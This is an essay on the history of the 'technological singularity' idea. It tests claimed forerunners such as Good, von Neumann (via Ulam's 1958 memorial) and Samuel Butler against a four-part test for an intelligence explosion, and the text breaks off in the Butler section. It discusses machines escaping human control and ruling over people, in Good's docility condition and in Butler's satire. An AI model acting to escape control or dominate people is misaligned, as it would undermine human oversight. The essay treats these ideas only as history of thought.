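# Did Early Writers Foresee the Singularity? The Reliability of the Claimed Forerunners Before 1965

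## The claimed forerunners and how to test them

The technological singularity is a supposed point past which technical change would make human affairs unrecognisable or impossible to predict. Most people now use the term to mean artificial intelligence overtaking human thought and then continuing to improve itself. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wider public with a 2005 book. By July 2026 the term was appearing in business news. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, had said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

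Histories of the idea start much earlier, usually with a line of famous names. Each name comes with a date and a single remark, and a reader who looks up the subject today will meet most of these:

| Forerunner | Date | The remark, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Marquis de Condorcet, French mathematician and philosopher | 1795 | Human powers can improve without any fixed limit |
| Samuel Butler, English novelist | 1863 | Machines evolve as living things do, and will one day rule over people |
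| Henry Adams, American historian | 1900s | History speeds up by a mathematical law |
| John W. Campbell, American science-fiction writer | 1932 | Machines build the better machines that succeed them |
| Alan Turing, British mathematician | 1951 | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people and take control |
| John von Neumann, Hungarian-American mathematician | printed 1958 | Technical progress seems to approach an "essential singularity" in history |
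| I. J. Good, British statistician | 1965 | The first machine cleverer than people sets off an "intelligence explosion" |

The lists start in different places. The first entry in *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a reading list from the online forum LessWrong, is Butler's newspaper piece of 1863, and the next is a lecture that Good gave in 1959. The British AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced the idea of a superintelligent machine back "at least" to Good and Turing. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a repost of a review from 2005, wrote that the term "apparently arose" in talks between von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, listed Turing for the rapid step from machine intelligence to machine takeover and Good for the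 intelligence explosion. These writers were tracing the origins of different things, including the term, the fear of machine takeover and the mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument

The mechanism has the clearest statement. Good had worked with Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The argument fills one paragraph of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper that is mostly a theory of how the brain represents meaning and how vast artificial neural circuits might do the same. It runs like this:

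1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

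The first two steps are a definition and a truism. The third needs slightly more support than Good gave it. A machine that is better than people at design would not necessarily be able to design something better than itself, though it is natural to suppose that it could, since its human makers had just designed something better than themselves with less ability.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. Suppose that each improvement is *r* times the size of the one before. If *r* is 0.5, all the improvements together never add up to more than twice the first (the sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … comes to 1/(1 − *r*) whenever *r* is below 1), and intelligence levels off. If *r* is 1.1, the gains grow without limit. Their speed depends separately on how long each round takes. If every round takes half as long as the last, an endless series of rounds fits into twice the time of the first, but if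 every round takes longer, the same gains could spread over centuries. Good gave no figure for *r* or for how the length of the rounds changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who defends the argument, described the threshold by analogy with nuclear fission, saying that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. In a later and much longer paper, Yudkowsky still treated the returns on added intelligence as an open problem.

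The sentence about the last invention holds only if the condition in the fifth step is met, and later writers have often left that condition out. The condition is also odd, because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. Yet Good was not writing a warning. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, took to mean that without one people would probably kill themselves off. (The same blogger had only ever seen the paper cited for its one famous paragraph.) Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

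Good did not claim to be first. Right after stating the condition, he remarked that it was curious how seldom people made the point outside science fiction, and he gave three references for his words about human intelligence falling behind. The best-known version was published in 1965, but Good had developed the idea earlier. According to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* transcribes, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. He had already described the idea in a lecture in 1959.

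Good did not use the word "singularity" either, as the technology site Gizmodo pointed out, but reference works still link him to it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, credits him with the concept. Whether that is right depends on what "singularity" means.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky sorted the talk about the singularity into three schools, and gave each a modest claim and a strong one.

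Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technical change feeds on itself, so it is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which a forecaster can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no outside observer can see. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future will be different in kind once technology produces something smarter than a human brain. The strong version rules out prediction altogether, because nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind would do, just as you can't know where a chess program will move unless you play as well as it does.

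The intelligence explosion is Good's idea. Intelligence creates technology, and once technology creates greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop keeps accelerating, running at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, until it reaches physical limits.

The modest claims are compatible, but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 is making a forecast that would be impossible under Vinge's strong claim, and is assuming a pace of progress that would not hold in an intelligence explosion. People who speak of "the singularity" as one thesis with a long history are therefore usually speaking of several, and a forerunner of one is not necessarily a forerunner of the others.

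A writer who counts inventions per century and finds the count rising ever more steeply has described accelerating change, but not thinking machines. Nor has that writer described a limit to prediction, since one can extend the curve to predict what comes next. A fable in which machines become our masters over a million years has superhuman machines but no intelligence explosion. The remark that Ulam attributed to von Neumann is about accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. It fits Kurzweil's meaning well and Vinge's fairly well, but it does not mention machine intelligence. Good's paragraph describes an explosion that starts with one machine and does not depend on a long history of accelerating change.

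In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that did most to fix the term, Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. By that standard, a writer who predicted rapid progress but not superhumanity is not a forerunner.

The same confusion affects the argument over whether the singularity has already come. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, and added that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds stronger successors with little human guidance. Altman, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explained, means a gradual change that starts while people are still in control and daily life looks normal, whereas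 Kurzweil means an unmistakable break. A reply to Altman from the University of Sydney judged his claim by Vinge's 1993 definition and insisted that the term "has a precise meaning", although it has had at least three meanings.

Sources disagree even about who came first. Quiggin credited Ulam and von Neumann with the term, History of Information credited Good with the concept, and Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge coined the word and that the event horizon was its original sense. Yudkowsky's account cannot be quite right, since Ulam used the word in print in 1958, though not in Vinge's sense.

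### A four-part test

If the claim is that someone foresaw the intelligence explosion, the text has to contain the intelligence explosion. That comes to four things:

1. Machines surpass human intellect.
2. Machines design better machines.
3. Each round of improvement speeds the next.
4. The result escapes human control or prediction.

Some parts are harder to satisfy than others. Many writers will meet the first or the fourth, because stories of created things that outgrow their makers are old, and so are predictions that the future will be beyond imagining. The second and third deserve the most attention because they distinguish Good's idea from a general unease about machines.

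The second part of the test requires machines to design their successors. A factory where machines only make copies of other machines does not meet this requirement, because nothing in it becomes more intelligent. Researchers now draw finer distinctions of this kind. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. The software loop alone may or may not be enough for an explosion. We shouldn't expect a Victorian writer to have made these distinctions, but it is fair to ask whether an early author described machines designing their successors or only assembling them.

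The third part of the test requires feedback, so steady improvement fails it. Machines that improved by the same small amount every year would eventually surpass people, but that would not be an explosion.

Good himself meets some parts of the test more clearly than others. His definition satisfies the first part and his argument satisfies the second. He meets the third only by using the word "explosion", since he stated no rates. He meets the fourth through his condition about docility and his remark, in the paper's opening paragraph, that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

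A test drawn from Good will naturally favor Good on the intelligence explosion. It is still the right test when a history puts Condorcet or von Neumann at the start of a line leading to superintelligent machines, because the intelligence explosion is the claim at issue there. An author who fails the test may still have foreseen the singularity in one of its other two senses, and should get credit for that.

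A sentence could pass all four parts and still be poor evidence, so four other questions matter. The first is whether the words are the author's own. Von Neumann's remark survives only in Ulam's summary of a conversation, printed after von Neumann's death. The second is whether the author meant them. Butler was a satirist, and a satirist can describe a takeover by machines to make fun of some other argument. The third is whether anyone published the words at the time, or whether they stayed in a typescript or a company's lecture series. The fourth is whether the people who later developed the idea read them. The first two questions determine whether a person held the idea, and the last two determine whether anyone got it from that person. A forgotten notebook could prove that its owner thought of the intelligence explosion a century early without showing where Good's version came from.

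### Why historians distrust forerunners

Historians of ideas have long objected to this sort of search, and the sharpest attack on it is *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), by the British historian Quentin Skinner. Mark Goldie, in *The context of The Foundations*, described it as Skinner's most cited article and as "strikingly polemical". Skinner argued that historians who already know a later doctrine tend to find it in older texts, and he called the results mythologies. In the mythology of doctrines, the historian expects every classic author to have had a view on every standard topic, and turns a few stray remarks into a theory. In the mythology of prolepsis, the historian describes what an author did in terms of its later significance, as if the author had been aiming at it.

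Skinner's example was the claim that John Locke's theory of signs anticipated the metaphysics of George Berkeley, who wrote a generation later. He called such remarks "meaningless", since Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley. *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* bases this objection on the principle that a description of what someone was doing can be correct only if that person could have understood it as a description of their action. An author writing in 1863 could not have recognised "warning of an intelligence explosion" as a description of what he was doing.

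Skinner was as strict about influence. He held that a historian who credits a later writer's doctrine to an earlier writer's influence must show that the two doctrines are really alike, that the later writer could not have found the doctrine anywhere else, and that the likeness is unlikely to be chance. By that standard he rejected two textbook cases, the influence of Thomas Hobbes on Locke and of Lord Bolingbroke on Edmund Burke. The second requirement alone would be hard to meet for most forerunners of the singularity, because clever machines that turn on people were a common idea by the 1930s.

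The American sociologist Robert Merton approached the problem from the history of science in *On Theoretical Sociology* (1967), and left more room for early insight. He graded how closely an earlier idea resembles a later one. In a prediscovery, the two are substantially the same. In an anticipation, they overlap, but the earlier author did not concentrate on the point or draw the same consequences from it. In an adumbration, the earlier author came vaguely near the idea and followed up almost nothing. Merton called the zealous hunt for such faint likenesses "adumbrationism".

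A search for forerunners nearly always succeeds, because the searcher starts from the finished idea and has several centuries of print to go through. Some sentence will look right, nobody counts the thousands that did not, and a modern reader fills in the missing steps without noticing. Merton's grades fit the four-part test fairly closely. An author who meets all four parts has made a prediscovery. One who describes machines designing better machines, but not progress that speeds up from round to round, has anticipated Good. Describing only cleverer machines, or only accelerating progress, is an adumbration.

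Still, ideas do have ancestors, and Merton himself looked for them. Jerry Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* reproduces the first footnote of Merton's 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of action, which lists earlier theorists of the subject from Machiavelli and Vico to Marx and Max Weber. He added that their contributions were "by no means of equal importance", a qualification that lists of forerunners tend to lack. Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people use it without citing its originator. If that happens, a missing citation is weak evidence against influence, and a historian who accepts only citations will systematically miss the ideas that spread best. Citations can also miss influence through conversation, which matters here because Good had worked with Turing.

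Skinner's principle is also limited to what we may say an author was doing. Locke was not trying to anticipate Berkeley, but a reader can still compare their sentences to see whether they make the same claim. *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation* loosens the method itself, treating the study of a text's linguistic setting as a valuable rule of thumb rather than a precondition of understanding the text. This seems the right weight to give it here, since setting matters a great deal for a joke or a eulogy and much less for a technical paper that states its premises.

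Resemblance, anticipation and influence need to be distinguished, and Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection has a well-known case of each. The Greek philosopher Empedocles imagined something that resembles it: creatures thrown together from random parts, of which only the workable ones survived. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, anticipated Darwin by setting out something very like natural selection in 1831, in the appendix to a book on timber for warships. Darwin conceded this in 1860 but said he had not known of the book, so Matthew did not influence him. Thomas Malthus, whose essay on population Darwin read in 1838, did influence him, though Malthus had no theory of new species.

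Good influenced Vinge as Malthus influenced Darwin, though Good's and Vinge's ideas are much more alike. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's paragraph, including its condition, so the influence is documented. Vinge wrote that Good had caught "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

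## Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

Von Neumann is the only early forerunner linked to the word "singularity" itself. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam had been von Neumann's friend for about 25 years and had worked with him at Los Alamos. Most of the article covers von Neumann's mathematical work, but the remark appears early, among recollections of what he was like to talk to.

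Ulam wrote that one conversation with von Neumann centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the [human] race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not explain this further and went on to discuss von Neumann's sense of humour.

### The sentence and its neighbours

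Ulam put no quotation marks around the singularity remark, although he used them freely elsewhere. He quoted von Neumann's surprise, at Los Alamos, that modern mathematics had turned out to be useful after all, and von Neumann's guess that one bomb calculation would take more arithmetic than the human race had done in its whole history. Ulam gave a setting for both of those quotations but none for the singularity remark. The remark is therefore Ulam's summary of a conversation, and the words "essential singularity" may be Ulam's own.

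Ulam gave no date either. He and von Neumann were friends from the early 1930s until von Neumann's death in February 1957, so the conversation could have taken place before or after the atomic bomb, and before or after the first electronic computers. This makes it harder to tell which technology they had in mind.

It is unclear whose opinion the sentence gives. Ulam attributed it only to "one conversation" and did not name the people in it, though von Neumann was almost certainly one of them, since the article is about him. Ulam also changed tense, writing that the conversation "centered" on progress, which "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. If he was reporting what von Neumann had thought, "gave" would have been more natural. With the present tense, he could have been describing how things looked to him in 1957, or how they had come to look to both men. The tense is weak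 evidence, because Ulam wrote the article hurriedly and in his third or fourth language. But he did not write that von Neumann said a singularity was coming, although later writers read the sentence that way.

The sentence just before the remark about a singularity seems to be on a different subject. Von Neumann had once worried that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Here Ulam quoted him directly, as saying that present curiosities might cease and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". If the next sentence continues that thought, the change in human affairs includes people losing interest in science, which is very different from an intelligence explosion.

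In the next paragraph, Ulam describes von Neumann's sense of humour. Among scientists, he wrote, von Neumann could make "illuminating, often ironical, comments on historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation". Some of the humour lay in statements "true only in the vacuous set". In logic, any claim about all the members of an empty set is true because no member can contradict it, so "every unicorn is white" counts as true. Ulam added that often only mathematicians could appreciate these comments. The singularity remark, which compares human history to a badly behaved function, fits his description very well.

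Still, there are good reasons to believe that the conversation took place. Ulam knew von Neumann well, understood his mathematics, and was writing for many readers who had known him too. He had nothing to gain by inventing a remark and then placing it in the middle of a paragraph. It is reasonable to accept that the two men talked about accelerating technology and where it was taking human life. It is less certain what exact words von Neumann used and how much importance he gave them.

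### The draft that Oppenheimer read

A file in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), dates the sentence to a few months before the article was published. On 30 December 1957 Ulam told Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, that he was sending him a "tentative and preliminary first draft" of the article. Ulam said it was uncorrected and "written in haste" to meet a deadline, and asked what he should leave out or add. Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and brought von Neumann there as a consultant, replied ten days later that Ulam had done a beautiful job and that he "would not change a word".

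The singularity sentence is on the eighth page of the draft, worded exactly as the Society printed it. It was already in the first version that Ulam showed Oppenheimer, less than eleven months after von Neumann died, so no editor supplied the phrase and Ulam did not develop it over the following months.

Oppenheimer does not count as a second witness. He did not say that he was present at the conversation, or that von Neumann ever told him anything similar. He was praising a typescript of some sixty pages, and his letter does not mention this sentence. At most, we can infer that nothing in the typescript struck him as so unlike von Neumann that he had to object. Even that is weak evidence, because people rarely object to an obituary that one friend has written for another.

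Ulam still changed many words, several of them close to the sentence. He changed the "divination" of new truths that von Neumann admired in other people to "intuition", and a joke about statements true in the vacuous set to one about statements true *only* there. He also added a story about a trip to a mathematical meeting at Duke University, when von Neumann amazed his companions with his knowledge of the Civil War battlefields they were passing. Ulam gave a place and an occasion for this story, but not for the singularity conversation in the same paragraphs. Perhaps he no longer remembered them or thought the remark too slight to need them.

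Ulam returned to von Neumann several times in later life. In his autobiography, *Adventures of a mathematician* (1991), he recalled that he had once undertaken to write a book on von Neumann's scientific life. Planning it had made him think about how a few people working in abstract mathematics and physics had changed the world, and he still marvelled that scribbles on a blackboard "could change the course of human affairs". The 1958 report also uses the words "human affairs", but here Ulam was marvelling at what science had already done, not describing a coming singularity. The record of a lecture he gave in June 1976, Ulam (1976), lists his relationship with von Neumann and their discussions of mathematical physics, quantum theory and hydrodynamics. A reprint of the lecture, Ulam (1986), in *Von Neumann*, opens with the future of computing. The singularity remark would have fitted naturally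 there, but Ulam instead pointed to biology, where he expected the same ideas and technology to have great possibilities soon.

None of this proves that Ulam never told the story again, but those who cite the remark rely on his 1958 article and have not produced a second telling. One citation appears to refer to an independent source, page 157 of a biography of von Neumann that Ulam supposedly published that year. It must be a garbled reference to the same article, which ends on page 49.

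### What an essential singularity is

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Readers can easily miss this because "essential" has an ordinary meaning too.

A singularity of a function is a point where the function breaks down. Some singularities are harmless. The function x²/x has no value at x = 0, because that would mean dividing by zero, but it equals x everywhere else, so one can fill the gap with a 0. A pole is more serious. The function 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward 0. Even so, a pole is easy to remove. Multiplying 1/x by x leaves the constant 1, and multiplying 1/x³ by x³ does the same.

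No power of x can cure an essential singularity, which is why MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, describes essential singularities as "poles of infinite order". The standard example is e^(1/x), where e is a constant of about 2.718:

| x | 1/x | e^(1/x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | about 485 million |
| −0.05 | −20 | about 0.000000002 |
| −0.1 | −10 | about 0.00005 |

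On one side of zero the function explodes, and on the other it all but vanishes. Writing it out as a sum shows why no power of x helps:

e^(1/x) = 1 + 1/x + 1/(2x²) + 1/(6x³) + 1/(24x⁴) + …

Multiplying by x³ makes the first four terms finite at zero, but the fifth becomes 1/(24x), which still blows up there, and the infinitely many terms after it blow up even faster.

The behaviour is stranger still when x can be complex. Near a pole, a function gets large from whatever direction one approaches, but near an essential singularity it has no limit, finite or infinite. For example, the equation e^(1/x) = 5 has the solutions x = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any whole number. These solutions approach zero as k grows, so the function equals 5 infinitely often within any distance of zero, however small. The same is true of every other value except zero.

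The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks that von Neumann, or Ulam, meant the phrase "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on the blog Backreaction, she warned readers not to mistake "essential" for filler, and took the phrase to mean that prediction breaks down. Her example is the function e^(−1/x). As x shrinks to zero from above, the function and all its derivatives go to zero. A forecaster who knew only those values at that point would predict zero from then on, but just past it, at x = −0.1, the function is about 22,000.

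This is a good picture of human affairs failing to continue as we know them, but a poor one of "ever accelerating progress", because the function flattens out as it nears the singularity. A better example is e^(1/x), where x is the time left before some date. It climbs faster and faster as the date approaches, much faster than a function does near a pole, and immediately afterwards it is close to zero, so it fits both halves of Ulam's sentence. But Ulam named no function, quantity or date, and anyone who knows enough complex analysis can find an example to fit.

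Accelerating progress alone would not call for the term "essential singularity". In Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones pointed out that ordinary exponential growth has no singularity. A machine that gets 20% better every year eventually becomes enormously good, but its quality is always finite. To reach infinity at a definite time, the percentage has to keep rising, as it does for a quantity that grows like 1/x, where x is the time remaining. This kind of singularity is called a pole, and a mathematician who wanted to say that progress would become infinitely fast could have used that simpler word.

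The setting favours the technical sense, at least as an allusion. Both men were mathematicians, as were nearly all the article's readers, and Ulam used similar language in the paragraphs around the remark. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. There is never more than one consistent way to do this. The extension cannot pass through a singularity, although in the complex plane it can often go around one, an option that has no equivalent in history. So "could not continue" is quite possibly a pun, by which Ulam, or von Neumann, meant that the usual method of forecasting from the past would fail at this point.

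Before publication, Ulam changed the draft's "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French term, to the usual English one. He left "essential singularity" alone, so he was presumably content with it as mathematical English. But his ease with such phrases also makes it more likely that he, rather than von Neumann, supplied this one. The technical sense was therefore probably intended as a metaphor that colleagues would enjoy. It does not make the sentence a mathematical model of history or help to establish what was accelerating.

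### What von Neumann published in 1955

Von Neumann's (1955) *Can we survive technology?* is a much better source for his views on that question. He wrote this account of the next 25 years for *Fortune*, an American business magazine, which had commissioned a series on "the fabulous future". Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, describes the other contributors, who included the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, as largely cheerful. Von Neumann, by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the world was in "a rapidly maturing crisis".

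Von Neumann was specific about what was speeding up. He said the industrial revolution had always consisted of cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and reactions, and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective. He argued that people had mostly used these improvements to carry out larger operations in the same time, rather than to do things faster, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Businesses, armies and states grew to cover more of the Earth.

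The size of the Earth limits growth of that kind. For a century and a half, new technology had spread into new territory, and this had absorbed the tensions it caused. By 1955 hardly any territory was left, and von Neumann wrote that "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room". His clearest example was weapons. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat, and he thought that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry might decide a war before the other side could develop a countermeasure.

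So the crisis in the essay comes from a growing system reaching a fixed boundary. This differs from a mathematical singularity because nothing becomes infinite, and the danger would exist even if technology kept growing without accelerating. The consequences, though, sound much more like Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980 and wrote that nobody could say how it would end or what would replace it.

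In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann traced automation from the governor on James Watt's steam engine to vacuum tubes and semiconductors. Machines with as many as 10,000 tubes already performed millions of "regulated, preplanned actions" a second, with only a few errors a day or week. He had no doubt that industry and government would use them to control factories and to plan logistics and the economy. He called the sum of progress in control "explosive", but he was writing about the flow of information within organisations and mechanisms, not an intelligence explosion. The machines carry out plans that people have made, and he did not suggest that they would outthink people or design their own successors.

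He also knew how fast computers were improving. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece reprinted in his collected works, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years. He used this as an example of how complicated the weapons business had become, then discussed calculating the paths of missiles. He did not extend the trend to the human brain and beyond, as a later futurist would have.

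Von Neumann was willing to speculate. The essay predicts that energy may be free within a few decades, like "the unmetered air". It spends several pages on deliberate control of the climate, including the possibility of starting an ice age to annoy other countries, and warns of "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". Once people could control the climate, he thought, "perhaps all our present involvements will seem simple". Climate control is the technology in the essay that comes closest to outgrowing human institutions altogether.

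Von Neumann proposed a modest remedy, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and, in time, new political forms. He rejected a ban on dangerous technologies because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and because a ban would need an authority so powerful that its existence would mean the world's political problems were already solved. He thought abolishing war would be much better, but doubted that fear of destruction would restrain people for long. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and ended by asking for "patience, flexibility, intelligence", by which he meant human intelligence. He also took some comfort from humanity's record of coming through similar tests "after varying amounts of trouble".

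This is less final than "could not continue", though the words "as we know them" bring the two statements closer. In a world with new political forms and a managed climate, human affairs would continue, but not as anyone in 1955 knew them.

### Crisis, thinking machines or a joke

Ulam's sentence can be read in at least three ways. It may be about a general crisis of technology and society, or about machines more intelligent than people. It may also have been a clever aside with little meaning behind it, which Ulam kept because he liked it.

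The essay and the rest of Ulam's article both support the first reading. Near the end of the article, Ulam wrote that von Neumann "strongly believed" nuclear energy would change human society more deeply than any earlier discovery "in the previous history of the race". This is nearly the same phrase as in the singularity sentence, but here both the technology and whose belief it was are clear. The passage was already in the 1957 draft. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and was fortunately wrong. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, concludes from Ulam's singularity sentence that "the singularity could be another name for doomsday". That goes a little further than the evidence, since the conversation was about changes in how people live, which implies that people survive. But it is the right sort of reading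 for a man who helped to design the bomb and spent his last years on the commission in charge of it.

Most histories depend on reading Ulam's sentence as being about machines, and many writers assume that it is. The bookseller J. F. Ptak, for example, quoted the sentence in full and then said it was reported to be the first use of "singularity" for a point at which artificial intelligence creates a race of super-intelligent, artificially enhanced people. The sentence mentions neither artificial intelligence nor enhanced people. Lit Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, an extract from a biography by Ananyo Bhattacharya, credits von Neumann with coining the term and then turns to what an artificial superintelligence might do with us. Bhattacharya attributes those speculations to later "thinkers", but a reader could easily conclude that von Neumann started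 them.

The reading isn't absurd, since von Neumann spent much of his last decade on computers and a theory of automata, including lectures on machines that reproduce themselves, and he could have talked to Ulam about where this work was leading. His wife Klára recalled, in an account retold by the writer Konstantin Kakaes, that he woke one night in early 1945 and told her that he and his colleagues were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history", if there was any history left. He was working on both the bomb and the computer at the time, and according to Klára, the computers scared him more.

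If that is accurate, he thought computers might matter more than nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that he expected them to surpass human intelligence. He knew that computers would make the hydrogen bomb possible, which was reason enough to fear them. Klára's account is also secondhand, so it adds little support to Ulam's.

The *Fortune* essay may be weaker evidence against the machine reading than it seems, because a government official writing for businessmen might leave out wilder ideas that he would share with an old friend. But von Neumann wrote about ice ages in it, so he cannot have been very cautious. Ulam had no such reason for caution in 1958, and his article has a section on automata, where a remark about machines overtaking people would naturally belong. That section describes a theory that might help mathematicians to formalise "the workings of an organism and of the nervous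 system itself", but it does not mention superhuman intelligence. The singularity sentence appears thirty pages earlier, next to von Neumann's worries about the standing of pure science. Even Vinge, in his notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), listed Ulam's tribute under the notion that progress may become too complex and rapid to comprehend, which he distinguished from his own notion of superhuman intellect.

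Von Neumann made at least one other joke in the same style. Bhattacharya writes that shortly after Hiroshima, von Neumann remarked "semiseriously" that exploding stars were advanced civilisations which, "having failed to solve the problem of living together", had achieved togetherness by "cosmic suicide". This matches what Ulam described, a comment on human society put in scientific terms and told with a straight face. If Ulam had summarised it in one sentence without the punch line, it would look today like a theory of astronomy.

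That example also suggests that the remark could have been both a joke and a reference to a real crisis. Von Neumann made the quip about supernovae because he was afraid of nuclear war. Ulam's paragraph begins with an "apprehension" and the next one with a sense of humour, and the remark comes between them. Most likely, the two friends were discussing a real worry, the one von Neumann set out in 1955, and one of them put it in mathematical terms. It is impossible to know how seriously they took the idea of a single point in history, because irony depends on tone and Ulam did not record the tone of the conversation.

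### The remark under the four-part test

The sentence fails the first two parts of the test for Good's idea because it mentions neither a machine that surpasses human intellect nor one that designs a better machine.

Ulam's report partly meets the third criterion. It describes progress as "ever accelerating" but gives no reason for the acceleration, and it doesn't say that one round of improvement speeds up the next. The *Fortune* essay comes closer because it describes a feedback loop in which energy, control and communication each strengthen the other two. But people remain part of that loop, and von Neumann held that their reaction times set its pace and assumed this limit would remain. Good's argument removes the limit by giving the design of new machines to something much more capable than a person.

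The fourth part fits fairly well. If human affairs as we know them cannot continue past a certain point, nobody can use earlier history to predict what follows, and probably nobody controls it.

On Merton's scale, this is a faint adumbration of the intelligence explosion. Von Neumann has a far stronger claim as a forerunner of the singularity in Kurzweil's sense of accelerating change. The essay is better evidence for that claim than the conversation, because he wrote it himself, it has a date, and it explains what is accelerating and why that is dangerous. The histories presumably quote Ulam instead because the essay does not contain the word "singularity".

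## Samuel Butler and other satirists read as prophets

The doubt about Samuel Butler, unlike the doubt about von Neumann, is whether he meant his words. He wrote them himself, a newspaper printed them on a known date, and he kept revising them for nine years.

Butler (1835–1902) went to New Zealand in 1859, after finding that he could not in good conscience become a clergyman, and farmed sheep there for about five years. Darwin's *Origin of Species* reached him soon after it came out, and he later told Darwin that it had "thoroughly fascinated" him. In December 1862 he defended the theory in a dialogue in the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. An anonymous writer, whom Butler took to be the Bishop of Wellington, answered with contempt, and the quarrel ran in the paper until 22 June 1863. On 13 June the *Press* printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines", which Butler had written under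 the name "Cellarius".

### The argument

In the letter, which appears in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler compares the lever, the supposed ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He says machines have advanced with "gigantic strides", while plants and animals have hardly changed. So he proposes to treat machines as a new kingdom of nature, with species, varieties and even useless rudimentary organs inherited from earlier models. Among machines, "subservience to the use of man" takes the place of natural selection. He traces the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that clocks may one day die out as the great reptiles did.

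Butler then asks what will succeed humans as the ruling species, and answers that it will be the machines we are building. He argues that people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for them what intelligence has done for us. Over a very long time, he predicts, we will sink to second place, and the machines will keep us as we keep horses and dogs. They will treat us well because they will need us to feed them, mend them and help them breed. Butler ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that our servitude has already begun.

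The 1872 novel *Erewhon* is set in an imaginary country that punishes illness as a crime and treats crime as an illness. Its people have also destroyed all the mechanical improvements of the previous three hundred years, and a traveller gets into trouble for arriving with a pocket watch. Three chapters, the "Book of the Machines", give the traveller's version of the treatise that persuaded them to destroy the machines.

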